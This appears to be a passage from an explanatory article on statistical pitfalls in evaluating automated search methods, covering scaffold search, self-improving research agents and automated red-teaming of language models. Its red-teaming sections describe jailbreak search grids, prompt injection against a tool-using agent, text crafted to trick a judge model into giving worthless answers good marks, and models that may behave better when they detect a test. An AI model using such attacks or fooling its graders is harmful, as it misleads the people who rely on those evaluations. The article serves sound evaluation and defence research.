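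All three chosen scaffolds did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two sets of problems. The majority votes' accuracy fell by only about 5 points, and that drop probably happened because the 2025 problems were harder.

Luck could explain the rest of the drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 attempts per problem to reduce the standard deviation of an accuracy score to half a point. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points, and the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it was. When the researchers repeated the tests with ten attempts, the chosen scaffolds scored lower on the 2024 problems too. The scaffolds chosen by ShinkaEvolve and by independent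 sampling were now indistinguishable, with a probability of improvement of 0.49.

Sixty attempts for every candidate would take too much compute, so the paper recommends an evaluation cascade. It tests every candidate with fewer attempts, then retests the best 20 per cent with more. This takes about half the compute of giving every candidate the larger test. The second round is also a selection, so the winner still needs a test on data that neither round used. For that test, the researchers recommend at least 300 answers, with ten attempts at each of 30 problems.

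They also propose choosing by the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a candidate beats one run of every alternative. This extends the probability of improvement to more than two candidates. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20 per cent, while another scores 12 per cent nine times out of ten and 100 per cent the rest of the time. The second has the higher mean, 20.8 per cent, but the first wins nine comparisons in ten.

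When there are many candidates with the same mean, the probability of dominance favours those whose scores vary most. Suppose 21 scaffolds have the same mean score, but one has a standard deviation of 3 points and the other 20 have a standard deviation of 1 point. To dominate, a scaffold has to beat the best of the 20 others, and the one with the widest spread is most likely to score that high. Its probability of dominance is about 27 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent for each of the others. Someone who wants reliable results should therefore also look at the mean and the spread.

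Independent sampling with the cascade and the probability of dominance found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the test problems. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which requires no search.

### False improvements in automated research

Searches for better training methods have the same problem, with seeds in place of test items. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied how to pay people and AI agents for improving a shared program. If a check compares one run of the new code with one run of the old and accepts any improvement, a change that does nothing will pass half the time. They tested this on a small language model with a change that only renamed a variable, and the change passed 8 times out of 20.

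Requiring a minimum improvement often helps less than people might expect. Zanolini and Le also simulated a contest in which the check averaged three runs of each program and required an improvement of at least one standard deviation of the measured difference. A change that did nothing still passed 16 per cent of the time.

An error rate of one in six can mean that most accepted changes are useless. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 10 improve the program by exactly the required minimum and 90 do nothing. About half of the useful changes will pass, because their measured gains are as likely to fall above the minimum as below it, and so will about 14 of the useless ones. The agent would accept about 19 changes, of which about 5 improve the program.

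Four times as many runs would halve the noise. With the same minimum improvement, only about one useless change in 44 would pass. In the example, the agent would keep five real improvements and two false ones.

Someone who proposes changes can also exploit the noise by submitting a useless change many times. In the simulated contest, which had a $20,000 budget, Zanolini and Le added a participant who submitted 100 copies of the current best program. This participant collected $16,707 on average when payment depended on the runs that had decided acceptance, and $6,172 when it depended on new runs. The copies still earned money in the second case because lucky new runs earned a payment and unlucky ones cost nothing. A fee of about $62 per submission reduced the expected profit to zero, provided no submission was noisier than planned.

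A similar problem has already occurred in ECDSA.Fail, a public challenge to design more efficient quantum circuits. The score is exact for any given test inputs, but the inputs depend on the submitted file, which includes a number that has no effect on the circuit. Participants could change this number until they got favourable inputs, and of 400 accepted submissions, 19 changed nothing else. Drawing the inputs after submission would prevent this.

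Some automated systems already retest their winners before building on them. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that trained a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a card game with a lot of chance. The agents registered about 10,000 experiments in 20 days but delivered only 23 versions, each after a new test on seeds not used to choose it. The researchers later compared all 23 on three unseen seeds, with 24,576 games each. The share of games won rose from 1.9 per cent for the first version to 41.5 per cent for the last, far more than chance could produce in that many games.

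A second test loses its value if the loop uses it to make decisions. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) found that when agents edit machine-learning code, their gains carry over less and less to held-out data as the search continues. It used three separate scores: one for the agents to improve, one for an automatic check on their progress, and one that no part of the loop could read. Shin (2026) likewise added a final held-out test to an agent's search for forecasting methods.

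More data can make a score more precise, but it won't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In *MLE Agents* (2026), agents tried 64 changes to a large commercial ranking model and kept 10, but the offline gains did not reliably carry over to real users. The score gave too much weight to searches where the user's choice was easy to predict.

### Keeping the code or trusting the idea

Even when a change is a real improvement, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from it. The agent will usually decide that the idea behind the change is good and try more ideas like it. But it has tested only one program based on that idea, and another may do worse.

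Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured this difference. They fixed written descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as a new way to filter its inputs, and had AI agents implement each idea several times. On each of 18 tasks, they chose the idea whose five programs had the best average and kept the highest-scoring program. Then they compared that program with 12 new implementations of the same idea, on data that had played no part in the choice. One group of agents worked under tight limits and the other had more freedom. These are the average gains over the original classifier, in percentage points of accuracy:

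| | Limited agents | Freer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Chosen program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second is mostly due to the winner's curse, though the programs also had slightly more training data in the final test. The third row is lower still because the chosen program really was better than most programs based on its idea. A user should therefore keep that program, much as the courier firm should keep its 485 km route, but someone who wants to build on the idea should expect less than half the benefit.

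Seeds explain little of this variation, since most programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Some of it comes from new programs that failed to run, which counted as a large loss. The averages also depend heavily on a few tasks. On the typical task, the chosen program and the new ones differed by only about 0.03 points. Among the freer agents' programs that followed their instructions faithfully, the average difference fell from 0.33 points to 0.01 when the researchers left out one task.

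### A research agent that rewrites itself

The keep-if-better rule matters most when it is used to change the researcher itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, grades the new agent on a set of research tasks, and keeps it if the grade is the highest so far. The grade is averaged over several attempts at each task and is based on data that the agent being graded never sees. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Of two repeat runs, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

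These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. Suppose no rewrite made the agent better or worse, so that grades differed only by luck. The second grade would beat the first half the time, the third would be the highest so far a third of the time, and so on. Over 99 rewrites, a run would produce about four new records on average, and roughly one run in nine would produce seven or more.

The case for AIDE² rests instead on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. The final agent beat its starting version on all of them. It also matched or beat an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed over two years. On weather forecasting, a subject the grading tasks did not cover, both evolved agents tested found nearly the same improvement with every seed, which luck in the grading could not produce.

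It is harder to say whether all seven rewrites helped. The benchmark tests covered the agents produced by the fifth and seventh accepted rewrites, and each did better than the other on two of the four benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues say some such variation is to be expected when a grade combines very different tasks. A falsely accepted rewrite could produce the same pattern. Grading the agents from before and after each rewrite again, with new seeds, would help distinguish the two explanations.

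## Can comparisons of automated red-teaming searches be trusted?

Automated red-teaming uses the same kind of loop as the research agents, but it searches for inputs that make a model fail, and a judge scores the model's responses. The results vary from seed to seed, as in any such search. They also depend on what the researchers count as a success, and the definitions behind many published success rates differ so much that comparing the rates means little.

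### Looking for many failures at once

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring results tends to fill up with variations on one success. A developer who fixes the weakness they share will stop all of them but learn nothing about the model's other weaknesses. Quality-diversity search instead keeps many different successes, even if most score lower than the best.

The usual way to do this is with a grid. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use one with 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack, which makes 154 cells. In outline, the search works like this:

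1. Propose a prompt and collect the target model's response.
2. Have judge models score how harmful the response is, and label the kind of harm and the style of the prompt.
3. Find the cell with those two labels. Store the prompt if the cell has room, or if it scores higher than the weakest prompt already there.
4. Aim for another cell, using the stored prompts as a guide, and repeat.

A prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so a strong attack of one kind can't displace a weaker attack of another. Researchers report coverage, the share of cells filled, and the quality-diversity score, the sum of the best scores in each cell. If there are 154 cells and scores run from 0 to 1, a search that found one perfect attack and nothing else would get a quality-diversity score of 1 out of a possible 154.

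Both measures increase with the number of prompts tried, because more prompts fill more cells. They also depend on how accurate the labels are, because a mislabelled prompt can fill a cell that the search never reached.

### What makes two attack success rates comparable?

Two attack success rates can be compared only if they cover the same goals, use the same counting rule and number of tries, and come from judging with similar errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy with medical trials. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year rate, that does not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

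The number of tries can change the result enormously. Despite its name, an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals reached, where a goal is one harmful request from a list. Many teams count a goal as reached if any of their tries works. If every try has the same independent chance of success, the best-of-k formula gives the chance that at least one works:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
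|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |

An attack that works on 1 per cent of tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A rival that works on 30 per cent of tries but is tried only once would appear about half as good, even though it is 30 times as effective per try.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this fault. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89 per cent of goals against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for GCG, an established method. Their attack collected 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got only one response per goal. It builds its prompts over 500 optimisation steps, so a fairer test could have used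 the prompts from 392 of those steps.

Nobody can correct the comparison afterwards from the two percentages alone, because the effect of extra tries depends on how the success rate varies between goals. Suppose a model complies with 20 per cent of tries overall. If it always complies with a fifth of the goals and never with the rest, 49 tries at each goal will succeed on only 20 per cent of them. If it has a 20 per cent chance of complying on each try, whatever the goal, 49 tries at each will succeed on practically all of them.

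Chouldechova and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they repeated Huang's experiment with 49 responses per goal under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent, except under the most random settings. But the rate for 49 tries rose as sampling became more random, because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The greater vulnerability originally reported under some settings was therefore largely a result of counting the best of many tries.

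Repeating the plain request is the natural baseline here, as simple sampling was for program search. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per goal but made each plain request only once. Against a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the plain requests succeeded 31 per cent of the time and the best attack 88 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues made the same plain requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, and achieved 83 per cent of the goals. They used a different judge, so the 5-point difference from the best attack means little. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60 per cent on this model, and may well be worse than making the plain request 50 times.

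The goals also need checking. Chu's list of 160 harmful requests includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which any model could safely answer. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Two were clearly allowed, and seven were borderline. The original study had concluded from these requests that OpenAI's models were especially weak on political activities, but a high success rate on harmless questions isn't evidence of that. Even with a better list, comparing kinds of harm is difficult because the requests in one category may be easier than those in another.

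Some papers try many prompt templates on a set of goals and report the best template's success rate on those same goals. This tends to overstate how well the template works, because it was picked partly for its luck on those goals (the winner's curse). Testing it on a second set of goals would remove this bias. Readers often can't tell how a paper calculated its success rate, since "Top-1" can mean either the share of goals that at least one try reached or the success rate of the single best template.

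### The judge's mistakes

Even with the same goals and tries, two models can get different scores because the judge reads one of them better. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both really give in to half of all attacks. The judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's responses, but it makes different mistakes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the judge detects | 76% | 90% |
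| Harmless responses it wrongly counts | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

For model A, the measured rate is 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 16 = 46 per cent. Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the difference between the first two rows. For model A, this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or one half. Learning the error rates requires labelling a sample of responses by hand for each model and each attack method, which few papers do.

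These errors can reverse a ranking. In one published test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge scored an attack as successful on 24 per cent of goals against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language-model judge, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent. Judge errors can also differ between attack methods, since prompts full of meaningless characters may produce confused responses that a judge misclassifies as harmful.

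False alarms also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then 100 tries per goal will give a success rate of 63 per cent against a model that never misbehaves. Huang's team reduced this risk by sending only one of the 392 responses to the final judge. However, they picked that response using a scoring model trained in the same way as the judge, so the two may share some mistakes.

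The program that reads the judge's verdict can affect an attack's measured success as much as the judge does. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) searched for text that would trick a judge model into giving a worthless answer a good mark. In one task, the judge wrote a few comments and a mark out of ten, and a standard program took the first number in brackets as the mark. Sometimes the judge had quoted that number from the attack. When the researchers repeated the searches with a program that took the last number instead, the average success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest prompt layout fell from 81 per cent to 1 per cent.

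### One lucky seed

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, show how little we can conclude from a few runs. They adapted Go-Explore, a search method from reinforcement learning that stores the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They used it to search for cases in which an AI agent followed malicious instructions hidden in material it had read. The agent was built on GPT-4o-mini and could read files, send email and run commands.

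Go-Explore needs a rule for deciding whether two situations are the same. One configuration compared only which tools the agent had used, and the other also compared the user's messages. The researchers ran each with five seeds and counted findings, meaning episodes that set off a security detector:

| Configuration | Mean findings per run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 1.8 | 1.3 |
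| Tools and messages | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The second configuration found more than twice as many on average. But the standard error of the difference is √(1.3²/5 + 6.0²/5), or about 2.7, and the difference is 2.8. Two identical methods would differ by at least one standard error about a third of the time. If the true difference really were 2.8, the run-count rule would require about 38 runs of each configuration to detect it reliably. (The 6.0 seems to come from dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate divides by one less, which would raise the requirement to about 47.)

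Almost all of the difference comes from one run of the second configuration, which produced 16 findings with seed 42. The other four runs of that configuration produced 7 in total, an average of 1.75, which is almost the same as the first configuration's average.

Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that comparisons based on a single seed are unreliable, but most of their other experiments used only seed 42. For example, they report that adding bonus rewards to the second configuration made exploration collapse, because findings fell from 16 to 1. But 16 was unusually high for that configuration, and 1 is close to its average with the other seeds, so the rewards may have had no effect.

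Reusing seed 42 didn't remove run-to-run variation. In the main comparison, the tools-only configuration produced nine findings in total across five seeds, including 42. In a later experiment, a single agent with the same configuration and seed 42 produced 14 findings in a shorter run. GPT-4o-mini's replies probably differed between the two experiments, since the seed controls the search but not necessarily the model.

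Counting findings is also a poor measure of success here, because between 70 and 90 per cent of them were false positives. The researchers call an attack verified if the agent read a malicious instruction, immediately took a dangerous action, and the action succeeded. The bonus rewards alone led to 18 findings but no verified attacks, whereas a set of prompts aimed at particular tools led to 13 findings and one verified attack. The prompts ranked higher only when verified attacks were counted, and that ranking depends on a single attack.

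Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds, but warn that this may not hold elsewhere. They added the seeds in only one order, starting with seed 42, so the average began at 16 and then fell. If they had added seed 42 last, the average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and jumped to 4.6 with the fifth.

A final experiment combined up to 100 agents with different seeds. The first 20 found four types of verified attack. Using all 100 raised the total number of attacks to 54 but added no new types. Quality-diversity search is designed to avoid this outcome, though one series of runs can't show whether there was a fifth type to find.

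### What recent papers kept equal

Other recent papers were more careful, in different ways. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (January 2026), Shelar and Desell added speciation to an existing evolutionary red-teaming program. Speciation, which groups similar prompts and keeps several groups going, is meant to produce diversity without a fixed grid. They tested four versions of the idea in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026).

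| Study | Runs per method | Kept equal | Baseline's settings | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | 5 in one comparison, 1 in most others | mostly time | no tuning described | mean and spread |
| Shelar and Desell, January | 5 | number of generations | listed, no tuning described | none |
| Shelar and Desell, November | 10 | 2,000 prompts per run | no tuning described | bootstrap intervals |
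| Wang and colleagues | 5 | evaluations and training steps | from the baseline's own paper | rank-sum test |
| Gros and Gleave | 18 | rounds and test items per search | same search against every defence | bootstrap intervals |

The headline result of Shelar and Desell's January paper is a highest toxicity score of 0.73 with speciation and 0.47 without. Each is the maximum over five runs, so one lucky run could have produced the whole gap. The 95th percentile of all the prompts found was slightly lower with speciation, at 0.30 against 0.31. Any gain was therefore among a few extreme prompts, where luck has the most influence. The median of the ten best prompts was also higher with speciation, at 0.66 against 0.45, but ten close variants from one run could have produced that gap too. Both methods ran for 50 generations, but they may not have made the same number of queries. Shelar and Desell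 describe their results as preliminary.

Shelar and Desell's November study fixed most of these problems. Each run started from the same 50 prompts and evaluated 2,000. The main measure was the average score of the 50 best prompts in a run, which depends much less on one lucky prompt than the maximum does. Its median over ten runs was 0.60 for the original program and 0.63 to 0.80 for the four versions with speciation.

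Shelar and Desell compared two ways of forming groups, each with two measures of similarity. The newer way led by 0.050 with one measure (95 per cent interval −0.113 to 0.215) and by 0.156 with the other (−0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero, so they did not claim that either way was better. Judging by the width of these intervals, confirming a true lead of 0.156 would take about 21 runs per method, and confirming one of 0.050 would take about 220. A run took around 20 hours on one processor, so confirming the smaller lead would take almost 9,000 hours of processor time.

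Tuning was less even. Shelar and Desell chose the thresholds for forming groups after studying 3,139 prompts from earlier runs, and they describe no similar preparation for the original program. But they chose thresholds that formed sensible groups, not those that gave the highest scores, so their choice probably gave speciation less of an advantage than ordinary tuning would have.

The study also shows why researchers should measure diversity directly. The version with the most groups, typically 89, did not have the highest scores or consistently more varied top prompts. Another version put nearly all its grouped prompts into one group and still tied for the highest score. That version had 70 ungrouped prompts in its top score range, and 34 of them came from a single starting topic.

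Wang and colleagues reported a much larger difference. With five seeds per method, their quality-diversity search scored 102.2 against Llama 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The best competing method, GFlowNets, scored 80.2, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Five runs are more than enough to establish a gap that large, and the results were similar for two other target models.

Tuning can't easily explain the gap either. The settings that both methods shared came from the GFlowNets paper, so they should suit that baseline. When the researchers varied two settings of their own method on one target, its score ranged from 87.3 to 99.6, always above the 77.0 that GFlowNets scored there.

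Wang and colleagues scored every method on how well it filled the grid's cells, which is also what they had rewarded their own attackers for during training. GFlowNets seeks variety more generally and got no such reward. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells suggests that the average filled cell was about equally harmful for both methods, at roughly 0.7 against Llama 3.1. The new method won because it filled 96 per cent of the grid, compared with 74 per cent for GFlowNets. That is an advantage for a tester who wants the grid's 154 combinations, but it doesn't mean that the attacks were stronger.

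The researchers checked whether their attackers had merely learned to exploit the judge of attack style. They had an unrelated model relabel the styles, and the new method still scored higher, 96.2 to 71.7. But they didn't rescore harmfulness, so the same judge provided both the training reward and the final harm scores. A second harm judge would show whether some of the 96 per cent are false positives.

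Gros and Gleave compared defences rather than attacks, which raises a different kind of tuning asymmetry. Attacks developed against an old defence may fail against a new one only because nobody has adapted them yet. The researchers therefore ran a fresh search against each defence, using three attacker models with six seeds each. Every search had seven rounds to find a text that worked on 20 test items. They then measured the best text from each search on 60 new items, so the winner's curse did not inflate its score.

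The 18 searches against one defence often gave very different results, with some finding a text that nearly always worked and others finding almost nothing. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling both the searches and the test items, with the same items for every defence. Resampling only the items would have made the intervals too narrow, because it would have treated the 18 texts as the only ones a search could find.

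Presenting untrusted text to the model as the output of a software tool made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly less successful in only one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The researchers had expected this presentation to be safer, because developers tell models to give tool output the least authority.

### Doesn't only the worst case matter?

A red-teamer could object that a search should be judged by its best run rather than its average, because attackers can try as often as they like and share whatever works, and a single success may be enough to cause harm.

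One dangerous response is enough to show that a model has a flaw, however lucky the search was, just as a record-breaking route exists no matter how rarely the planner finds it. Chouldechova and colleagues say that their argument isn't aimed at red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". The developer should fix the flaw without waiting for more seeds. But someone does have to confirm that the response is dangerous, and most of the Go-Explore findings would have failed that check.

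Choosing between search methods is different, because the next user will get new runs. The relevant measure is the expected best result from k runs, and the best run in a paper is a very rough guide to it. One of five Go-Explore runs with the second configuration produced 16 findings. If one run in five does that well, a tester who makes five runs has a 67 per cent chance of at least one such result. But one success in five is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent, so the tester's chance could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

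Gros and Gleave took the objection seriously and also reported the 75th percentile of their 18 searches, the level that the best quarter reached. They avoided the maximum because one lucky search could determine it. The table shows success rates on a task where the attacker tries to get a wrong maths answer marked as correct:

| Model | Mean, ordinary prompt | Mean, text as tool output | 75th percentile, ordinary prompt | 75th percentile, text as tool output |
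|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 43% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 80% | 88% | 86% |

The ordinary prompt's advantage depends on the measure. By the mean, the ordinary prompt is about 30 points safer for all three models. At the 75th percentile, it has almost no advantage for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.5-flash, because the best searches usually defeat either layout, but for GPT-5.4 the gap grows to 54 points. An attacker who runs four independent searches has a 68 per cent chance that at least one reaches the 75th percentile, so the last two columns are a better guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

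Comparing worst cases instead of means doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4's 54-point gap is 7 to 84 points, wider than the interval for the difference in means. The worst case also depends on the number of searches, as any best-of-k result does, so ranking two systems by the worst failure found requires equal effort against both.

### What finding no failure can prove

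A developer whose search finds no harmful responses may want to report that the model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how high the true rate of harm could still be. If n independent prompts produce no harmful response, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, the limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

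Whether that is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is. A model that fails on 1 per cent of such prompts would almost never get through all 520 without a failure, but one that fails on 0.1 per cent would do so 59 per cent of the time. The second model would fail about a thousand times in a million similar requests. It takes about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of missing a 0.1 per cent failure rate below 5 per cent.

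Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Many test sets contain families of reworded prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse the others in that family. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in families of 25 and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones.

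The results of an adaptive search should be judged by the number of independent attempts rather than the number of prompts. A tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has made one attempt. In an automated search, each independent attempt means starting again with a new seed. If 18 searches failed, the upper limit on the next search's chance of success would be about 15 per cent, however many thousands of queries they had used.

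A search's failure to break a model is also weak evidence that the model is safe if the search breaks nearly every other model. Suppose a search breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is safe improve by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If it instead breaks 85 per cent of acceptably safe models, the factor is only 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, and even five independent failures improve the odds less than one failure of the first search. Readers cannot tell from a high attack success rate alone which of these searches a laboratory has used.

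Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which the same search is run against a model known to have the weakness. If the search rarely finds the weakness there, its failure on the new model proves very little. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their search succeeds against them. Even a good control can mislead if the new model detects the test and behaves better than in normal use.

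## What should a report of an improved method contain?

A report of an improved method should let readers judge how much of the gain could come from unequal tuning or from luck. It should also state what resources the gain requires and where it applies. Much of this requires only fuller reporting of runs the researchers have already made.

### An invented red-teaming comparison

Every number in this example is invented. A team has added a step to a program that searches for prompts that make a chatbot break its developer's policy. Each run sends 2,000 prompts to the chatbot. The team counts confirmed failures, meaning distinct responses that two people, who don't know which method produced them, agree break the policy. It compares the old and new programs like this:

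1. Before starting, write down the target model, the counting rule, the budget per run, the number of runs and the planned analysis.
2. Tune both methods in the same way, trying 12 configurations of each with three seeds per configuration. This takes 72 runs.
3. Choose one configuration of each method and make no further changes.
4. Run the two chosen configurations on 20 new seeds each, which takes another 40 runs.
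5. Report every run, the average gain with its confidence interval, and the cost.

The baseline finds 14 confirmed failures per run on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the variant finds 17, with a standard deviation of 6. The gain is 3 failures per run, or 21 per cent, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.5. This is some evidence that the new step helps, but the data are also consistent with no gain. Even if the true gain is 3 failures per run, a comparison with 20 runs of each method had only about a 40 per cent chance of giving a significant result. Under the run-count rule, each method needs about 54 runs.

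A careless report could make the same data look decisive by comparing the variant's best run with the baseline's average. The best of the variant's 20 runs would find about 28 failures, so the team could claim to have doubled the baseline's average of 14. But the baseline's own best run would find about 23.

With 40 seeds each and the same averages, the interval would be about 0.5 to 5.5, which excludes zero. But the team shouldn't add 20 seeds just because the first 20 fell short, since testing at the 5 per cent level after each batch raises the chance of a false positive to about 8 per cent. Before running any seeds, the team could either commit to 40 or plan both tests and use a level of about 2.9 per cent for each. With these averages, the result at 40 seeds would also be significant at that stricter level.

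### Separate seeds for tuning and reporting

The team could save 40 runs by reporting the scores from the tuning stage, but those scores are biased even when both methods get equal tuning. Suppose all 12 configurations of the variant are equally good, each averaging 17 failures. An average over three runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the best of the 12 averages would be about 22.6. For the baseline, the same calculation gives 18.7. The apparent gain would be 3.9 failures instead of 3, because picking the best average inflates the more variable method's score by a larger amount.

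This kind of drop is common in practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies of self-improving AI systems, including one called Athanor. When Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates with more seeds, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores.

The two stages should therefore use different seeds, and the paper should list both sets. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) gives the two sets separate lines in its checklist for papers on evolutionary search. New seeds only remove the luck of particular runs, though. If the team tuned both programs on one list of harmful requests, it needs a held-out list to claim that the gain extends to other requests.

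### What to disclose

A compact record of the invented comparison could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | one named version of one chatbot, one list of requests, the counting rule |
| Tuning effort | 12 configurations with 3 seeds for each method, plus 15 earlier trial runs of the variant |
| Ranges searched | lowest and highest value tried for each setting, and the value chosen |
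| Runs | all 72 tuning runs and all 40 reporting runs, with seeds, including any that failed |
| Budget per run | 2,000 queries to the chatbot, plus the cost of the attacking model, the judge and human checking |
| Simple baseline | 2,000 independently sampled prompts per run, 20 runs |
| Result | 14 (s.d. 5) against 17 (s.d. 6), gain 3, interval −0.5 to 6.5 |
| Held-out result | the same comparison on requests that played no part in tuning |

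The 15 earlier runs belong in the record because they were also part of the tuning. The search ranges let readers spot a poorly tuned baseline. If the baseline's best setting is at the edge of its range, for example, a better one may lie outside it.

For red-teaming, Kaur recommends stating what counts as one trial, how many trials the testers conducted, how many produced harm, and how strongly the trials cluster. In the invented comparison, each run counts as one trial, however many prompts it sends.

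The way crashed runs are counted can change the conclusion. Suppose two of the variant's 20 runs had crashed and the other 18 averaged 17 failures. Leaving out the crashed runs keeps the average at 17, while scoring them as zero lowers it to 15.3 and cuts the lead from 3 to 1.3. Zero is the right score if the method caused the crashes, since its users would get them too. If a server outage caused them, the team can fairly repeat the runs, provided it set that rule beforehand and applies it to both methods.

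The report should state the budget in the units the user pays in. Both programs send 2,000 prompts to the chatbot, but the variant might use more of the attacking model's time to write them. If its runs cost over 21 per cent more than the baseline's, it would find fewer failures per dollar. Chen and colleagues distinguish the cost of using a finished system, the cost of the search that produced it, and the full cost including failed candidates and human work. A method can beat the baseline when one of these costs is held equal and lose when another is, so a report that claims an "equal budget" should state which cost was equal.

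The simple baseline shows how much each search contributes. If sampling 2,000 prompts independently finds 13 failures per run, the old program finds only one more than sampling does, and the new program finds four more. The comparison still needs a strong rival method. LaTorre and colleagues warn that authors often compare a new algorithm only with basic ones or with its close relatives.

If peak results matter, the team can calculate a best-of-k curve from its 20 logged runs, for k up to about 4 or 5. This curve suits a tester who wants the single most effective prompt. A tester who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible will keep the failures from every run, so a curve showing the number of different failures found in k runs combined is more useful. A method with a lower average could do better on that measure if its runs repeat fewer of the same failures.

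When a variant combines several changes, readers also need to know which ones matter. The team can switch off one change at a time and measure the effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide to statistics for engineers and computer scientists, includes such tests in its minimum standard, along with the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the code, and a tuning procedure that covers the baseline too.

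### Checks inside an automated search

Software can carry out many of these steps. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an AI agent adjust the training of neural networks that steer a spacecraft towards a target. The agent could change only a fixed set of values in the training program, and before each run it had to write down what result would count as a failure. The system logged every attempt, including invalid ones.

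After a search, the system reran the best few configurations on new seeds and reported their new average instead of the best score from the search. It accepted an improvement only if this average beat the original configuration's by at least two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise and every new run satisfied any hard safety constraint. On one task, the gain was about 15 standard deviations. Random search over the same settings, with the same budget per experiment, did worse, and on a second task it found no acceptable solution.

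Jain and Linares then undid the agent's changes one at a time. On the first task, five of the nine changes clearly helped and four seemed to do nothing. Removing those four together made the result worse, so they kept all nine.

Their threshold works for large effects but would reject many real, modest ones. The invented red-teaming gain of 3 failures is 0.6 of the baseline's standard deviation, so it would fail this test even if a thousand runs confirmed it. The system also discards a new run if its training loss is more than twice that of the original run, on the assumption that the computer was overloaded. An unreliable method could also produce such a high loss, so a paper using this kind of rule should report how many runs were removed.

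### When the main run can happen only once

A laboratory that trains one very large model can't repeat the run with 20 seeds. It can still do most of the work on smaller models, in roughly this order:

1. Tune the old and new methods at several small sizes, and work out how the best settings change with size.
2. Compare the methods at those sizes with several seeds each.
3. Rerun the unchanged baseline code to measure the noise floor, at more than one size if possible.
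4. Make the large run, or one large run of each method, with settings predicted from the smaller models.
5. Report the repeated small-scale results and the single large result as separate claims.

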